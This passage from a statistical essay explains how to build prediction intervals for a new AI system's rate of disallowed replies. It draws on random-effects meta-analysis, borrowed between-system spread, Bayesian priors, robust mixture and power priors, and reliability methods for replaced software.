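With three studies, the multiplier of 12.7 makes the interval so wide that it almost never misses. As the number of studies grows, the multiplier falls quickly, but the estimate of τ² is still often much too small or zero, so coverage drops below 95%. In the middle rows, coverage is lower with ten studies than with five. Partlett and Riley tried k − 3 degrees of freedom and several other estimates of the standard error, but none consistently fixed the problem. Coverage can fall further when the studies differ in size. It was 85% with one study ten times as large as the other nine and a ratio of 0.5.

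The top row is much better than the others, and an AI developer can often reach it by grading more stored conversations, which reduces σ² without changing τ². People who combine clinical trials can't do this because they have to accept the sizes of those trials. If the spread for self-harm is similar to that for other types of content, τ²/σ² is about 1.5 with the present samples. Grading ten times as many replies would raise it to about 15.

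The coverage of individual intervals can also be far from the average. Mátrai and colleagues simulated 3,024 scenarios and calculated what share of all true effects each interval contained. One method they tested, a parametric bootstrap, simulates many plausible values of τ² instead of relying on a single estimate. Its average coverage stayed near 95% even with three studies. With five studies and large differences between them, about 60% of the bootstrap intervals contained more than 99% of true effects, while a small number contained only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. When differences between studies were small, many of the standard method's intervals also had low coverage. These intervals had an estimated τ² of zero and contained only about 40% of true effects, even with 30 studies.

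For a developer with a short record, an interval is therefore usually too wide and occasionally far too narrow, and a reader cannot tell which from the interval alone.

The assumption that true effects follow a bell curve mattered less. Average coverage hardly changed when Mátrai and colleagues drew the effects from skewed or two-humped distributions.

Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, also simulate many values of τ². Each of their 100,000 rounds has three steps, given here for AI systems:

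1. Draw a value of τ² at random, with values that fit the scatter of the past rates better coming up more often.
2. Given that τ², draw a value for the average. Its distribution comes from Edgington's method of combining p-values, which adds them up. For any candidate average, each past system contributes the probability of a result at least as high as its own, and the sum shows how well the candidate fits the whole record.
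3. Draw the new system's log rate from a bell curve with that average and that spread.

The prediction interval is the middle 95% of the simulated log rates. Unlike the standard interval, it can extend further on one side than the other, which makes it suitable when one past system had a much higher failure rate than the rest.

In their simulations, the new method's coverage was usually close to 95% with more than three studies. The standard interval was too wide with three studies and too narrow with five to 50 when the differences between studies were moderate. A version of the new method that used a single estimate of τ² often had coverage below 80% with three studies, so most of the benefit comes from allowing for uncertainty about τ². The parametric bootstrap performed about as well as the new method, and they acknowledge that it has more independent evidence behind it.

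All these simulations concern treatment effects in medicine rather than counts of rare failures. The sampling error of a log rate based on ten failures is noticeably lopsided, and with one or two failures a bell curve describes it badly. Higgins and colleagues recommend modelling the full counts directly with the binomial distribution when they are available. A developer always has these counts, so there is little reason not to model them this way.

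### Borrowing the spread from other failures

Better methods make the interval's 95% coverage more reliable, but three systems still provide little information about τ. To get an interval narrow enough to be useful, the forecaster needs information from another source.

The same three models have rates for other types of failure, and the spread among those rates is evidence too. Suppose that every type of disallowed content has the same between-system spread on the log scale, even though the average rates differ. The forecaster can then average the variances of the eight types other than extremism, which had only about six failures across all three models. The average is 0.182, which gives a shared *s* of 0.43. Each type contributes two degrees of freedom, so *t* has 16 and falls from 4.30 to 2.12. The prediction interval becomes

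typical rate ÷ or × exp(2.12 · 0.43 · √(1 + 1/3)), or a factor of about 2.8 either way.

The interval for hateful content narrows from 1 to 407 per 100,000 to 7 to 56, and it still contains GPT-5.4's rate of 39.0. The interval for self-harm is 1.9 to 15 per 100,000. All eight types' intervals contain GPT-5.4's rates, but, as before, these results come from one model and are not eight independent checks.

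The narrower interval can change a decision. Siemens and colleagues suggest reporting the expected share of comparable cases beyond a threshold, alongside the interval. If the ceiling is 50 hateful replies per 100,000, the spread in hateful content alone implies that about 16% of comparable systems would exceed it, compared with 4% using the borrowed spread. The one-sided 95% upper limit falls from 154 to 47 per 100,000, so an approver would refuse the release using the hateful-content spread but allow it using the borrowed one.

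Borrowing the shared value assumes that all types have the same spread, which can't be tested with only three systems. Hateful content had an *s* of 0.61, well above the shared value, and its true spread may also be larger. For example, a new filter for hateful language would change that rate and leave the others alone. If such filters are common, the spread differs between types, and the shared value makes the interval for hateful content too narrow.

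Sixteen degrees of freedom is also too many, because the rates for different types tend to rise and fall together from one model to the next. If the eight types contained only as much information as two independent ones, *t* would have four degrees of freedom and the factor would be 3.9. On the other hand, about a quarter of the shared variance is sampling error, which makes the interval slightly wider than necessary for the true rates.

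Leaving out extremism also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Applied to extremism, the factor of 2.8 would have given an interval of 0.2 to 1.5, well below GPT-5.4's 4.6. Including extremism in the average would have raised the factor to 4.8, but the interval would still not have contained 4.6. The log-rate calculation isn't suitable for such small counts, so a forecaster should decide to exclude them before seeing the result.

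A longer record would make borrowing less necessary. *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses* (Guddat, Grouven and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with eight trials of a drug for preventing influenza. The estimated τ was 0.4, close to the borrowed value here. The average odds ratio was 0.34, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.53. The prediction interval was 0.11 to 1.04, which extends about a factor of three either side of the average. Eight comparable AI systems that differed by a similar amount would give an interval about as wide without borrowing from other failures.

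### An informative prior on the spread

A Bayesian forecaster can use a prior to state which values of τ are plausible. One convenient choice is the *half-normal*, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero, which allows values of τ near zero. With a scale of 0.5, it gives a 95% probability that τ is below about 1. At such values, a system one standard deviation above the typical rate fails at most about 2.7 times as often as a typical one.

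If we combine this prior with the three rates for hateful content and ignore their small sampling errors, the 95% predictive interval is about 4 to 92 per 100,000. This is narrower than 1 to 407 mostly because the prior rules out implausibly large spreads. The three rates alone can't exclude a τ of 3, which would mean that two systems from the same developer routinely differ by a factor of 20 or more.

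The interval depends on the scale of the prior, which is an added assumption. Doubling the scale to 1 widens the interval to about 2 to 180. A forecaster therefore needs evidence for the chosen scale, such as the spreads among other developers' models or for other types of failure. Basing the prior on other types of failure is a weaker form of borrowing, because the rates for hateful content can still shift the estimate of τ away from the value those types suggest.

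Priors meant to be neutral don't solve the problem. With three systems and no sampling error, treating all values of τ as equally likely gives a *t* distribution with one degree of freedom and an interval even wider than 0.003 to 117,000. Such priors work better with more data, but they still affect the answer. Higgins and colleagues applied several to 14 studies that compared how well people with eating disorders and healthy people switch between tasks. The prediction interval for the standardised difference was −0.12 to 0.84 with a uniform prior on τ, and −0.008 to 0.73 with another common prior.

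*Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* tested 11 supposedly non-informative priors with 4 to 20 studies and values of τ up to about 0.45, a range that includes the spread borrowed above. Coverage depended strongly on the prior, and no prior gave accurate coverage with fewer than ten studies. Several, including the uniform prior on τ, tended to give intervals that were too wide, while others gave coverage below 95%, in one case below 90%. Two versions of the same prior performed quite differently, although the only change was setting its parameters to 0.001 or 0.01. With 15 studies and a τ of at least 0.32, five of the 11 priors gave accurate coverage.

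An AI developer with three or four past models is well short of that, so any prior on τ will influence the forecast. It is better to choose a prior openly, based on evidence about how much AI systems differ, than to accept a software default because its name sounds neutral.

### The range of past systems

A forecaster who distrusts both the bell curve and the prior can use the range rule, which assumes only exchangeability. The range from the lowest to the highest of *k* past rates contains the new one with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1), so reaching 95% takes 39 past systems. An approver who needs only an upper limit can use the highest past rate. The new rate is at or below it with probability k/(k + 1), so 19 past systems are enough for 95%.

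With three past systems, the range of their rates is a 50% prediction interval, and the highest rate is a 75% upper limit. Across nine types of content, GPT-5.4's rate fell inside the range only for harassment. It was above all three past rates for five types and below all three for the other three. If the types were independent, one or none of the nine rates would fall inside the range only about 2% of the time. They are not independent, so this may be one unusual model counted nine times, but it may also be a sign that the rates were drifting. The measured rates for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell with every release, and the rate for graphic violence rose with every release.

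Other methods that don't assume a bell curve still need data. According to Chebyshev's inequality, at least 95% of true rates lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. Higgins and colleagues call such intervals impractically wide, and calculating them requires the true average and standard deviation, which a forecaster doesn't know. Mátrai and colleagues tested a method that pulls each past estimate towards the mean to remove the effect of sampling error, then takes the interval's limits from the adjusted values. Its coverage was very low when there were few studies, and it gives a single number instead of an interval when the estimated τ² is zero.

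The range rule is simple and shows how little a short record can support, but a developer may never be able to use it at the 95% level. OpenAI released the four models in this example over about seven months. At that pace, a record of 19 systems would take about three and a half years to build, and a record of 39 would take more than seven. By then, few people would judge the oldest models exchangeable with the newest.

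## How each interval changes as evidence accumulates

A forecaster with data on only three past systems gets a very wide prediction interval. Collecting more data can narrow it, but the amount depends on the kind of data. More tests and more systems reduce different parts of the uncertainty, and neither reduces the largest part.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a forecaster predicts the failure rate that testers will measure in a new system, using the average log rate of *k* past systems. The prediction can be wrong for four reasons:

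- The new system's true rate differs from the true average of its class.
- The *k* past systems may, by chance, be better or worse than the class as a whole.
- Testers measured the past rates with sampling error.
- Testers will measure the new rate with sampling error too.

If these errors are independent, the variance of the total error is

τ² + τ²/k + σ²/k + σ²ₙ

where σ² is the sampling variance of a past system's log rate and σ²ₙ is that of the new system's. In Contini, Spence and Stanley, in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, only the last two appear, as the sampling errors of the current and the future mean. AI systems add the first two because a new system is not just another sample of an old one.

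The table applies the formula to an invented record, with figures close to those for hateful content in the GPT-5 series. The record has three past systems, a typical rate of 20 failures per 100,000 and a between-system spread of 0.6. Testers grade 200,000 replies from every system, including the new one, and find about 40 failures for each system, so each sampling variance is about 1/40.

| Source of error | Variance | Share of total | New data that reduce it |
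|---|---|---|---|
| Between-system spread | 0.360 | 70% | None from past systems |
| Error in the class average | 0.120 | 23% | More past systems |
| Sampling error in past systems | 0.008 | 2% | More tests of past systems, or more systems |
| Sampling error in the new measurement | 0.025 | 5% | More tests of the new system |

A forecast of the new system's true rate doesn't include the last row. The quantity in the first row can shrink only if the forecaster learns something that distinguishes the new system from the others, such as its size or the results of its first tests.

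### Widths for a growing record

The four variances don't account for error in the spread, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few systems. The multiplier *t* allows for this error. The next table gives the half-width of each 95% interval on the log scale, in units of the observed spread *s*. The last column uses the NIST formula for a single new system.

| Past systems | Half-width for the average | Half-width for the next system |
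|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 4.97 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 3.04 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.96 |

As evidence accumulates, the interval for the average shrinks to a point. The interval for the next system stops shrinking at 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, because 95% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its centre. Luh and Guo (2024), in *A Framework for Planning Sample Sizes Regarding Prediction Intervals*, call this the limiting interval and credit the idea to Meeker and Hahn.

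Most of the fall in the prediction interval's half-width between three and ten systems comes from learning τ, the spread between systems. If τ were known in advance, the half-width would fall only from 2.26 to 2.06. When τ has to be estimated, it falls from 4.97 to 2.37. Three systems give a poor estimate of τ, with the observed spread between 16% and 192% of the true spread in 95% of cases. With ten systems, the range is 55% to 145%.

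This uncertainty can be large, as it was in the seven clinical trials of corticosteroids for COVID-19 that Kronthaler and Held reanalysed. The estimate of τ² was 0.03, which suggests that the trials hardly differed, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 2.13. If τ² were 2.13, a trial one standard deviation above the average would have an odds ratio more than four times the typical one. In Kronthaler and Held's simulations, prediction intervals from different methods varied greatly in width with three studies but were similar with 50, so the choice of method matters less as the number of studies grows.

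The choice of interval can also change the conclusion. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis: a confidence distribution approach* (2018) compared several intervals on the same data. For a set of pain studies, the standard interval excluded zero, suggesting that the treatment would help in most settings, while the paper's own, wider interval included zero.

Thorlund, Imberger and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals*, looked at how long estimates of I² take to settle. I² is the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences rather than sampling error, or τ²/(τ² + σ²). They took 16 collections of more than 30 clinical trials each and recalculated I² year by year, each time leaving out the later trials.

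In 10 of the 16 collections, I² moved by more than 40 percentage points over the years. In one, on a drug combination for hepatitis C, it ranged from 0% to 81%. In the 13 collections where the estimate was not stable from the start, it took a median of 11 trials and 467 events (such as deaths or infections) to settle within 20 points of its final value. With two exceptions, the large swings ended by about 15 trials and 500 events.

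I² is an imperfect guide to τ because it rises as studies get larger, even if the true differences stay the same. Still, most developers have records for far fewer than 15 comparable systems.

Once a forecaster knows the spread fairly well, data from more systems narrows the prediction interval only slightly. Luh and Guo give a formula for how many past observations will probably bring a prediction interval within a chosen distance of its limiting width. When predicting a single new system, a forecaster needs 9 past systems for an 80% chance of getting within 50% of that width, 24 to get within 20%, and about 64 to get within 10%.

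An example from ASTM uses real measurements to show that more data narrows a prediction interval only up to a point. In 22 tests of adhesion on alloy specimens, the mean was 13.71 and the standard deviation 3.55. The confidence interval for the mean was 12.14 to 15.28, and the prediction interval for the next specimen works out at about 6.2 to 21.3. If the engineers tested another thousand specimens and the standard deviation stayed the same, the margin around the mean would fall from 1.57 to 0.22, while the margin for the next specimen would fall only from 7.6 to 7.0.

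### More tests or more systems

In the invented record of three systems, the 95% prediction interval for the new system's measured rate is about 0.9 to 436 failures per 100,000. A developer who finds this too wide might grade ten times as many stored replies from the same three systems. The table compares grading more replies with adding more systems, assuming that the between-system spread stays the same and that testers still grade 200,000 replies from the new system.

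| Record | Replies graded from past systems | 95% prediction interval, failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 systems, 200,000 replies each | 600,000 | 0.9 to 436 |
| 3 systems, 2 million replies each | 6 million | 0.9 to 427 |
| 5 systems, 200,000 replies each | 1 million | 3.0 to 132 |
| 10 systems, 200,000 replies each | 2 million | 4.6 to 87 |
| Unlimited systems, 200,000 replies each | Unlimited | 5.9 to 67 |

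Grading 5.4 million more replies from the same systems lowers the upper limit by about 2%, while grading 400,000 replies from two more systems lowers it by 70%.

The extra grading removes nearly all the sampling error in the past systems, but that error was only 2% of the variance to begin with, so the forecast hardly changes. This is easy to miss because the extra grading narrows the confidence interval for each past system's own rate by a factor of about three, and narrows the interval from pooling all the replies just as much.

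More tests do help when the past systems had very few failures. If testers had graded only 20,000 replies from each system, including the new one, they would have found about four failures per system, and sampling error would account for about 40% of the observed variance. Running ten times as many tests on every system would then narrow the prediction interval by about a fifth on the log scale. Extra tests of past systems can also improve the interval's coverage, as in Partlett and Riley's simulations.

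Developers can't create past systems on demand, but they may have some that they never measured. Measuring an older model that still runs, or a candidate they withdrew before release, could improve the forecast more than millions of further replies from models already in the record. Minor updates of one model help less because they tend to have similar failure rates. A forecaster who relies on ten of them will underestimate how much a substantially new system could differ.

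### When new data widen the interval

The table of half-widths holds *s* fixed, but every new system also changes *s*. A release with an unusual failure rate should widen the prediction interval.

If three systems have 15, 20 and 27 failures per 100,000, the prediction interval for a fourth is about 5 to 86. Suppose the fourth system then has a rate of 80. This is just inside the interval, but it raises the spread on the log scale from 0.29 to 0.73, and the prediction interval for a fifth system becomes 2 to 383. The confidence interval for the typical rate also widens, from 10 to 42 before the fourth system to 9 to 91 after it. As more systems are observed, the confidence interval eventually becomes arbitrarily narrow, but a single new system can widen it.

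The earlier interval was narrow because the first three systems happened to have similar failure rates, and the fourth showed that systems in this class can differ much more. A forecaster who dismissed the fourth system as a fluke would return to the narrow interval and would probably be surprised again. Forecasters should apply the same rules for choosing the reference class to a surprising system as to the others, and should exclude it only for a reason other than its failure rate.

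The prediction interval also widens quite often when nothing unusual has happened. With three past systems, it gets wider on the log scale if the next log rate is more than about 2.3 times *s* from the mean. With ten, the threshold is about 1.2 times *s*. If all the systems come from the same bell curve, the interval widens after 19% of releases with three past systems and 27% with ten.

Prediction intervals based on medical trials can also widen because of the order in which results are published. Thorlund and colleagues point out that trials with large, statistically significant benefits tend to be published first. Early results therefore look alike, and the estimated differences between trials grow when modest or negative results appear. If AI developers published good results sooner than bad ones, the first prediction intervals based on published failure rates would likewise be too narrow,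 and the estimated average failure rate would be too low.

### Old systems that no longer count

The last row of the table requires an unlimited number of comparable systems, but technology changes, and a model from several years ago may no longer be exchangeable with the next one.

Hard drives have the same problem. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) uses data from Backblaze, a backup company that has recorded the daily operation of its drives since 2013. Backblaze runs each drive until it fails or is replaced by newer technology, so the record keeps growing while some of the drive models in it go out of use.

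Lewis-Beck and colleagues estimate a separate lifetime distribution for each group of similar products, but link the groups in one model so that data from the other groups inform the estimates for those with few failures. They aim to predict further failures among drives already in service. This is easier than predicting failures for a drive model that nobody has used, and the between-system floor doesn't apply to it. Similarly, an AI developer can more easily forecast next month's failures from a model that has already been in use for a month than failures from the next release.

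If old systems drop out of the data as fast as new ones arrive, the prediction interval stops narrowing before it reaches the floor. For example, a developer that releases five systems a year and uses only those from the last two years will always have about ten, so the half-width stays near 2.37 times the observed spread.

The forecaster could give each system 20% less weight than the one released after it, instead of using a sharp cut-off. Even an endless record weighted this way would estimate the average only as precisely as nine equally weighted systems. The confidence interval would then stop narrowing too, so its ability to narrow indefinitely also depends on the class staying the same.

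Dropping the older systems from a set of ten and keeping only the latest four raises the multiplier of *s* from 2.37 to 3.56, so the interval widens unless the observed spread falls by at least a third. Old systems can also remain useful for estimating the spread after their average is out of date. If failure rates drift, a forecaster can look at the changes from one release to the next, which may be exchangeable even when the rates are not.

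### Prediction intervals for language models' benchmark scores

Far more public data exist on how well language models perform than on how often they fail. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used 285 models from 170 families to build prediction intervals for scores on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and instruction following. A family is a group of models with similar designs and training, such as the different sizes of Llama 3. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and amount of training data.

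Their model is a relative of the random-effects model. Each family has its own level in four hidden skills, drawn from a common bell curve. A model's skills depend on its family's levels, its number of parameters and its number of training tokens (pieces of text). Its expected score on a benchmark depends on those skills, and the actual score varies around the expected one. To predict an untested model's score, they repeat three steps many times:

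1. Draw plausible values for the formula's parameters, to allow for estimation error.
2. Draw plausible skill levels for the family, given the scores of its models that have already taken the tests.
3. Draw a score at random from the distribution that these values imply for a model of that size and training.

The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the prediction interval.

To test the method, Cai and colleagues withheld about ten models, including Llama-3-70B and Qwen-2-72B, and predicted their scores from a record that included smaller models of the same families. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed scores, though they don't report an exact percentage. This result is encouraging but doesn't establish 95% coverage, since intervals that were too wide would also contain nearly all the scores. The test also doesn't show how the intervals would perform for a family with no models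 in the record.

To separate the sources of width, they removed estimation error by fixing the parameters and the family's skills at their average values and repeating only the third step. The intervals stayed nearly as wide, so most of the width came from variation in the scores. This matches the lower rows of the table of half-widths, where the record is long enough that the floor accounts for most of the interval. For a developer with three past systems, however, more than half the width comes from not knowing the average and the spread.

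The remaining variation, which Cai and colleagues call intrinsic, depends on what their formula takes into account. It can include differences in training that size and token counts don't capture, as well as sampling error from the limited number of questions. When Cai and colleagues let the amount of variation depend on a model's size and training data, some intervals became narrower and others wider.

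In the same paper, single-number predictions from a formula based only on training compute were wrong by 14.2 percentage points on average. Also giving each family its own starting level reduced the average error to 4.8 points. Knowing what distinguishes systems can therefore lower the floor, unlike testing more systems of unknown type.

In the paper's simulations, most of the 95% confidence intervals for the formula's parameters had coverage close to 95%, but coverage for one parameter fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200. A small, constant bias in the estimate would explain this drop, because more data make the interval narrower even when it is centred on the wrong value.

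The benchmark scores in this study measure how often a model answers correctly, and they tend to rise with model size and training data. Nobody has shown that the rate of hateful replies or deleted files follows a similar formula, and a safeguard can change that rate suddenly without changing the model's size. Estimates of rare failure rates also have much larger sampling errors, relative to the rates themselves, than ordinary benchmark scores do. A developer could adapt the method by replacing model size with the type of safeguard or the training method, but would need failure rates from many more systems than most companies have released.

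## Combining the past record with the new system's first tests

The new system's own tests can make its prediction interval narrower than one based only on the spread between past systems, because they show how its failure rate compares with others in its class. At first there are few tests, so the forecaster combines them with the past record and has to decide how much weight to give each.

### From record to prior

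*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual Bayesian method, which comes from clinical trials. A random-effects model of past trials gives a probability distribution for the rate in the next one. The middle 95% of that distribution is the prediction interval, and the whole distribution becomes the prior for the new trial's data. Fitting one model to the old and new data together gives the same posterior.

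The prior is usually equivalent to far fewer observations than the past data contain. In one of Weber and colleagues' examples, eight earlier trials had more than 500 control patients, but the prior was equivalent to only 43 patients, 11 of whom responded. Response rates in those trials ranged from 12% to 37%, so the rate in a ninth trial was still uncertain even with data from 500 patients.

When the class average is known, the best estimate of the new system's rate is a weighted average of that class average and the rate in the new tests, with

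weight on the new tests = τ²/(τ² + σ²/m)

Here τ is the between-system spread, now measured on the ordinary scale of rates instead of the logarithmic one. The number of uses tested is *m*, and σ² is the variance of the result of a single use, which almost equals the failure rate when failures are rare. The sampling variance of the new system's measured rate is σ²/*m*. The weight on this measured rate is zero before any tests and approaches 100% as *m* grows. It reaches 50% when *m* equals σ²/τ², so if past systems were very similar and τ is small, it takes more tests to outweigh their record. If the class average is uncertain, the forecaster adds the variance of that average to τ².

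Suppose the past record gives a gamma prior with shape 4 and a mean of 20 failures per 100,000 uses. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has a long upper tail. This one has a standard deviation of 10 per 100,000 and a 95% range of about 5 to 44 per 100,000. Its spread on the log scale is 0.53, similar to the spread for hateful content in the GPT-5 series. Like a beta prior, it works as an imaginary record, here of 4 failures in 20,000 uses.

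Testers then find 18 failures in 50,000 uses, a measured rate of 36 per 100,000. Adding the real counts to the imaginary ones gives 22 failures in 70,000 uses, or about 31 per 100,000, with a 95% range of about 20 to 46. The new tests supply 50,000 of the 70,000 uses, so their weight is 71%. The formula gives the same weight, 10/(10 + 4), when τ² is 0.0001², σ² is 0.0002 and *m* is 50,000.

The table shows what would happen if the measured rate stayed at 36.

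| Uses tested | Failures | Weight on the new tests | Estimate per 100,000 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 20 | 5 to 44 |
| 25,000 | 9 | 56% | 29 | 15 to 47 |
| 50,000 | 18 | 71% | 31 | 20 to 46 |
| 200,000 | 72 | 91% | 35 | 27 to 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 360 | 98% | 36 | 32 to 39 |

After 50,000 uses, the exact interval from the tests alone would be 21 to 57, so including the past record mainly lowers the upper limit, which is the one that matters for approval. Using the record this way is justified only if the new system belongs to the class.

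### When the tests contradict the record

Now suppose that the 50,000 uses contain 60 failures, or 120 per 100,000. Adding the same prior gives 64 failures in 70,000 uses, which lowers the estimate to about 91 per 100,000. The range around that estimate is 70 to 115, which excludes the measured rate of 120.

The weight on the tests is still 71%, because it depends on how many uses the testers examined, not on what they found. But under this prior, the chance of 60 or more failures was only about 1 in 560,000, compared with 11% for 18 or more. It is much more likely that the prior is wrong about this system. Perhaps the system has a new tool, or someone removed a filter. In that case, the past systems are no guide to its failure rate, and pulling the estimate towards them understates the danger.

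Weber and colleagues explain that when the past record and the new tests conflict, the result depends on the prior's tails. Convenient priors such as the gamma have thin tails and always produce a compromise between the two. A prior taken directly from a random-effects model usually has heavier tails, so the new data largely override it when the conflict is strong.

A *robust mixture prior*, which *Robust meta‐analytic‐predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014) proposed, makes this happen faster. It combines the prior from the record with a much vaguer one:

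prior = w · (prior from the record) + (1 − w) · (vague prior)

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models, one that uses the record and one that does not. The weight *w* is the probability, before testing, that the record applies to the new system. After the tests, Bayes' rule updates *w* by multiplying the odds w/(1 − w) by the probability of the observed number of failures under the record's prior, divided by its probability under the vague prior.

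The example sets *w* to 80% and uses a vague prior equivalent to one failure in 1,000 uses. This prior has a mean of 100 failures per 100,000 uses and a 95% range of about 2.5 to 370.

| Failures in 50,000 uses | Measured rate per 100,000 | Estimate with the gamma prior | Probability that the record applies | Estimate with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 58% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 94% | 20 |
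| 18 | 36 | 31 | 86% | 32 |
| 25 | 50 | 41 | 62% | 45 |
| 35 | 70 | 56 | 15% | 68 |
| 60 | 120 | 91 | 0.03% | 120 |

With 18 failures, the mixture hardly changes the estimate. With 60, it gives the past record almost no weight, and the 95% range becomes 91 to 151.

If the vague prior is spread too widely, the analysis can favor the record even when the new results fit it poorly. With a uniform prior from 0 to 100%, the probability that the record applies after 35 failures would be 99% rather than 15%, even though a count that high had only a 1 in 530 chance under the record's prior. The uniform prior gives so little probability to rates near 70 per 100,000 that exactly 35 failures is even less likely under it than under the record's prior.

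Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. In an extreme case simulated by Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, the vague prior was almost infinitely wide, and the weight on the historical data stayed at 100% however much the new patients' results differed from those data. They suggest choosing *w* and the width together, since many different pairs lead to practically the same conclusions. In the example here, a uniform vague prior would behave much like the original one if *w* started at 0.8% instead of 80%, but *w* could then no longer be read as the probability that the record applies.

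A mixture also doesn't distinguish an unusual system from faulty tests. If a broken grader caused the 60 failures, the past record was the better guide, but the mixture discards it. A grader that misses every failure is more dangerous, because it would produce the row with no failures and lower the estimate to 4.1, below the gamma prior's 5.7.

### Power priors

A power prior discounts the past record by a fixed factor. The analyst takes the likelihood of the past data (their probability at each possible failure rate) and raises it to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. For a record of failures and uses, this is equivalent to multiplying both counts by a₀.

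Suppose the past systems had 120 failures in 600,000 uses, and the new system has had 18 in 50,000. With a₀ = 1, the analyst pools all the data, and the new results move the estimate from 20 to 21 failures per 100,000 uses. With a₀ = 0, the analyst ignores the past record, and the estimate is 36. With a₀ = 1/30, the past record counts as 4 failures in 20,000 uses, which is equivalent to the earlier gamma prior.

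Analysts typically try several fixed values and see how much the answer changes, according to Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. Reznik derives a formula for the best value, judged by how well the prior predicts the new data:

1/E = 1/N₀ + 2D/d

N₀ is the number of past observations, E = a₀N₀ is the number of observations they should count as, and *d* is the number of unknown quantities, here one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the old system's distribution of results is from the new one's. If D is zero, the record counts in full. Otherwise, E cannot exceed d/(2D), however long the record is. Applied roughly, this large-sample formula gives a limit of about 12,000 uses for a record with 20 failures per 100,000 uses if the new system's true rate is 36 per 100,000, and about 800 if it is 120.

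D is unknown because it depends on the new system's true rate, which the tests are meant to estimate. A rough guess is good enough, since Reznik shows that doubling the best a₀ reduces accuracy only a little. The between-system spread gives one. For small differences in rate, the limit on E is approximately σ² divided by the squared difference. Replacing that square with its average over systems, τ², gives σ²/τ², or 20,000 uses in the example.

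A fixed discount can't detect conflict between the old and new data. With a₀ = 1/30, the estimate after 60 failures is again 91. A *normalized power prior* treats a₀ as unknown and estimates it from the data, but it discounts the old data even when they agree with the new, as the title of *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) states. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a broad family of models that, as data accumulate, the distribution of a₀ concentrates at zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't concentrate at one if they agree perfectly. Reznik defends the first behaviour, since a tiny fraction of a huge record can still be a useful amount of data, but considers the second a real loss.

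With power priors, the analyst can give each past data set its own a₀, whereas the usual robust mixture keeps or drops the whole record together (*From priors to performance*, 2026). This is useful when the record is mixed, because a developer could discount data from a three-year-old chatbot heavily and data from last month's release only slightly.

Each of these methods requires the analyst to choose a number, and an analyst who has already seen the test results can choose it to get the desired answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, lists borrowing from earlier trials among its subjects. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) interprets this guidance as asking companies to justify priors based on earlier trials and to work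 out in advance, often by simulation, how the design will perform. Before testing, an AI developer could similarly simulate new systems with failure rates from, say, 5 to 200 per 100,000 and check how often the planned interval contains the true rate.

### A replacement that should be better

Sometimes the record covers only one predecessor, and the developer has good reason to think the new system is an improvement. Engineers face this when they replace the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what engineers can conclude from the old system's record in this situation.

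The method assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment, that tests are independent and representative of real use, and that the new system has passed all of them. The assessor states a probability *c* that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, states some belief about the old rate, and claims nothing else about the new system. As in Salako and Muhammad's method for a single system, the calculation then finds the worst-case prior that fits these statements, which here is the one that gives the highest expected failure rate.

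If the assessor knows that the old rate is exactly 100 per 100,000 and is certain that the new system is no worse, the worst expected rate for the new system is also 100 per 100,000, because it might fail as often as the old one. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the new system is no worse (*c* = 90%), the worst expected rate before testing is about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the new system is worse, and in that case it might always fail.

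Tests without failures soon rule out such disasters. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old rate is at most 100 per 100,000 (0.1%) and 90% sure of the improvement. The worst expected rate falls from 11% before testing to 0.5% after 10 tests and 0.104% after 1,000. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the system passes, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow both systems to have a rate of exactly 0.1%.

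An assessor who can state a full distribution for the old rate does better. The table uses one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, with a mean rate of 100 per 100,000. Its second column, calculated here for comparison, shows the result of using the old system's distribution unchanged as the new system's prior.

| Clean tests | Old distribution used as the prior | Worst case, certain of the improvement | Worst case, 90% sure of it |
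|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 50 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 14 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |

*Expected failures per 100,000 uses*

After 100,000 clean tests, the old distribution gives about a third of the worst-case rate, so using it is less cautious than it looks to someone who is sure the new system is better. As in Salako and Muhammad's comparison, clean tests quickly rule out the high rates in that prior, but the assessor's stated belief also allows a moderate rate, and a system with a moderate rate can pass many tests.

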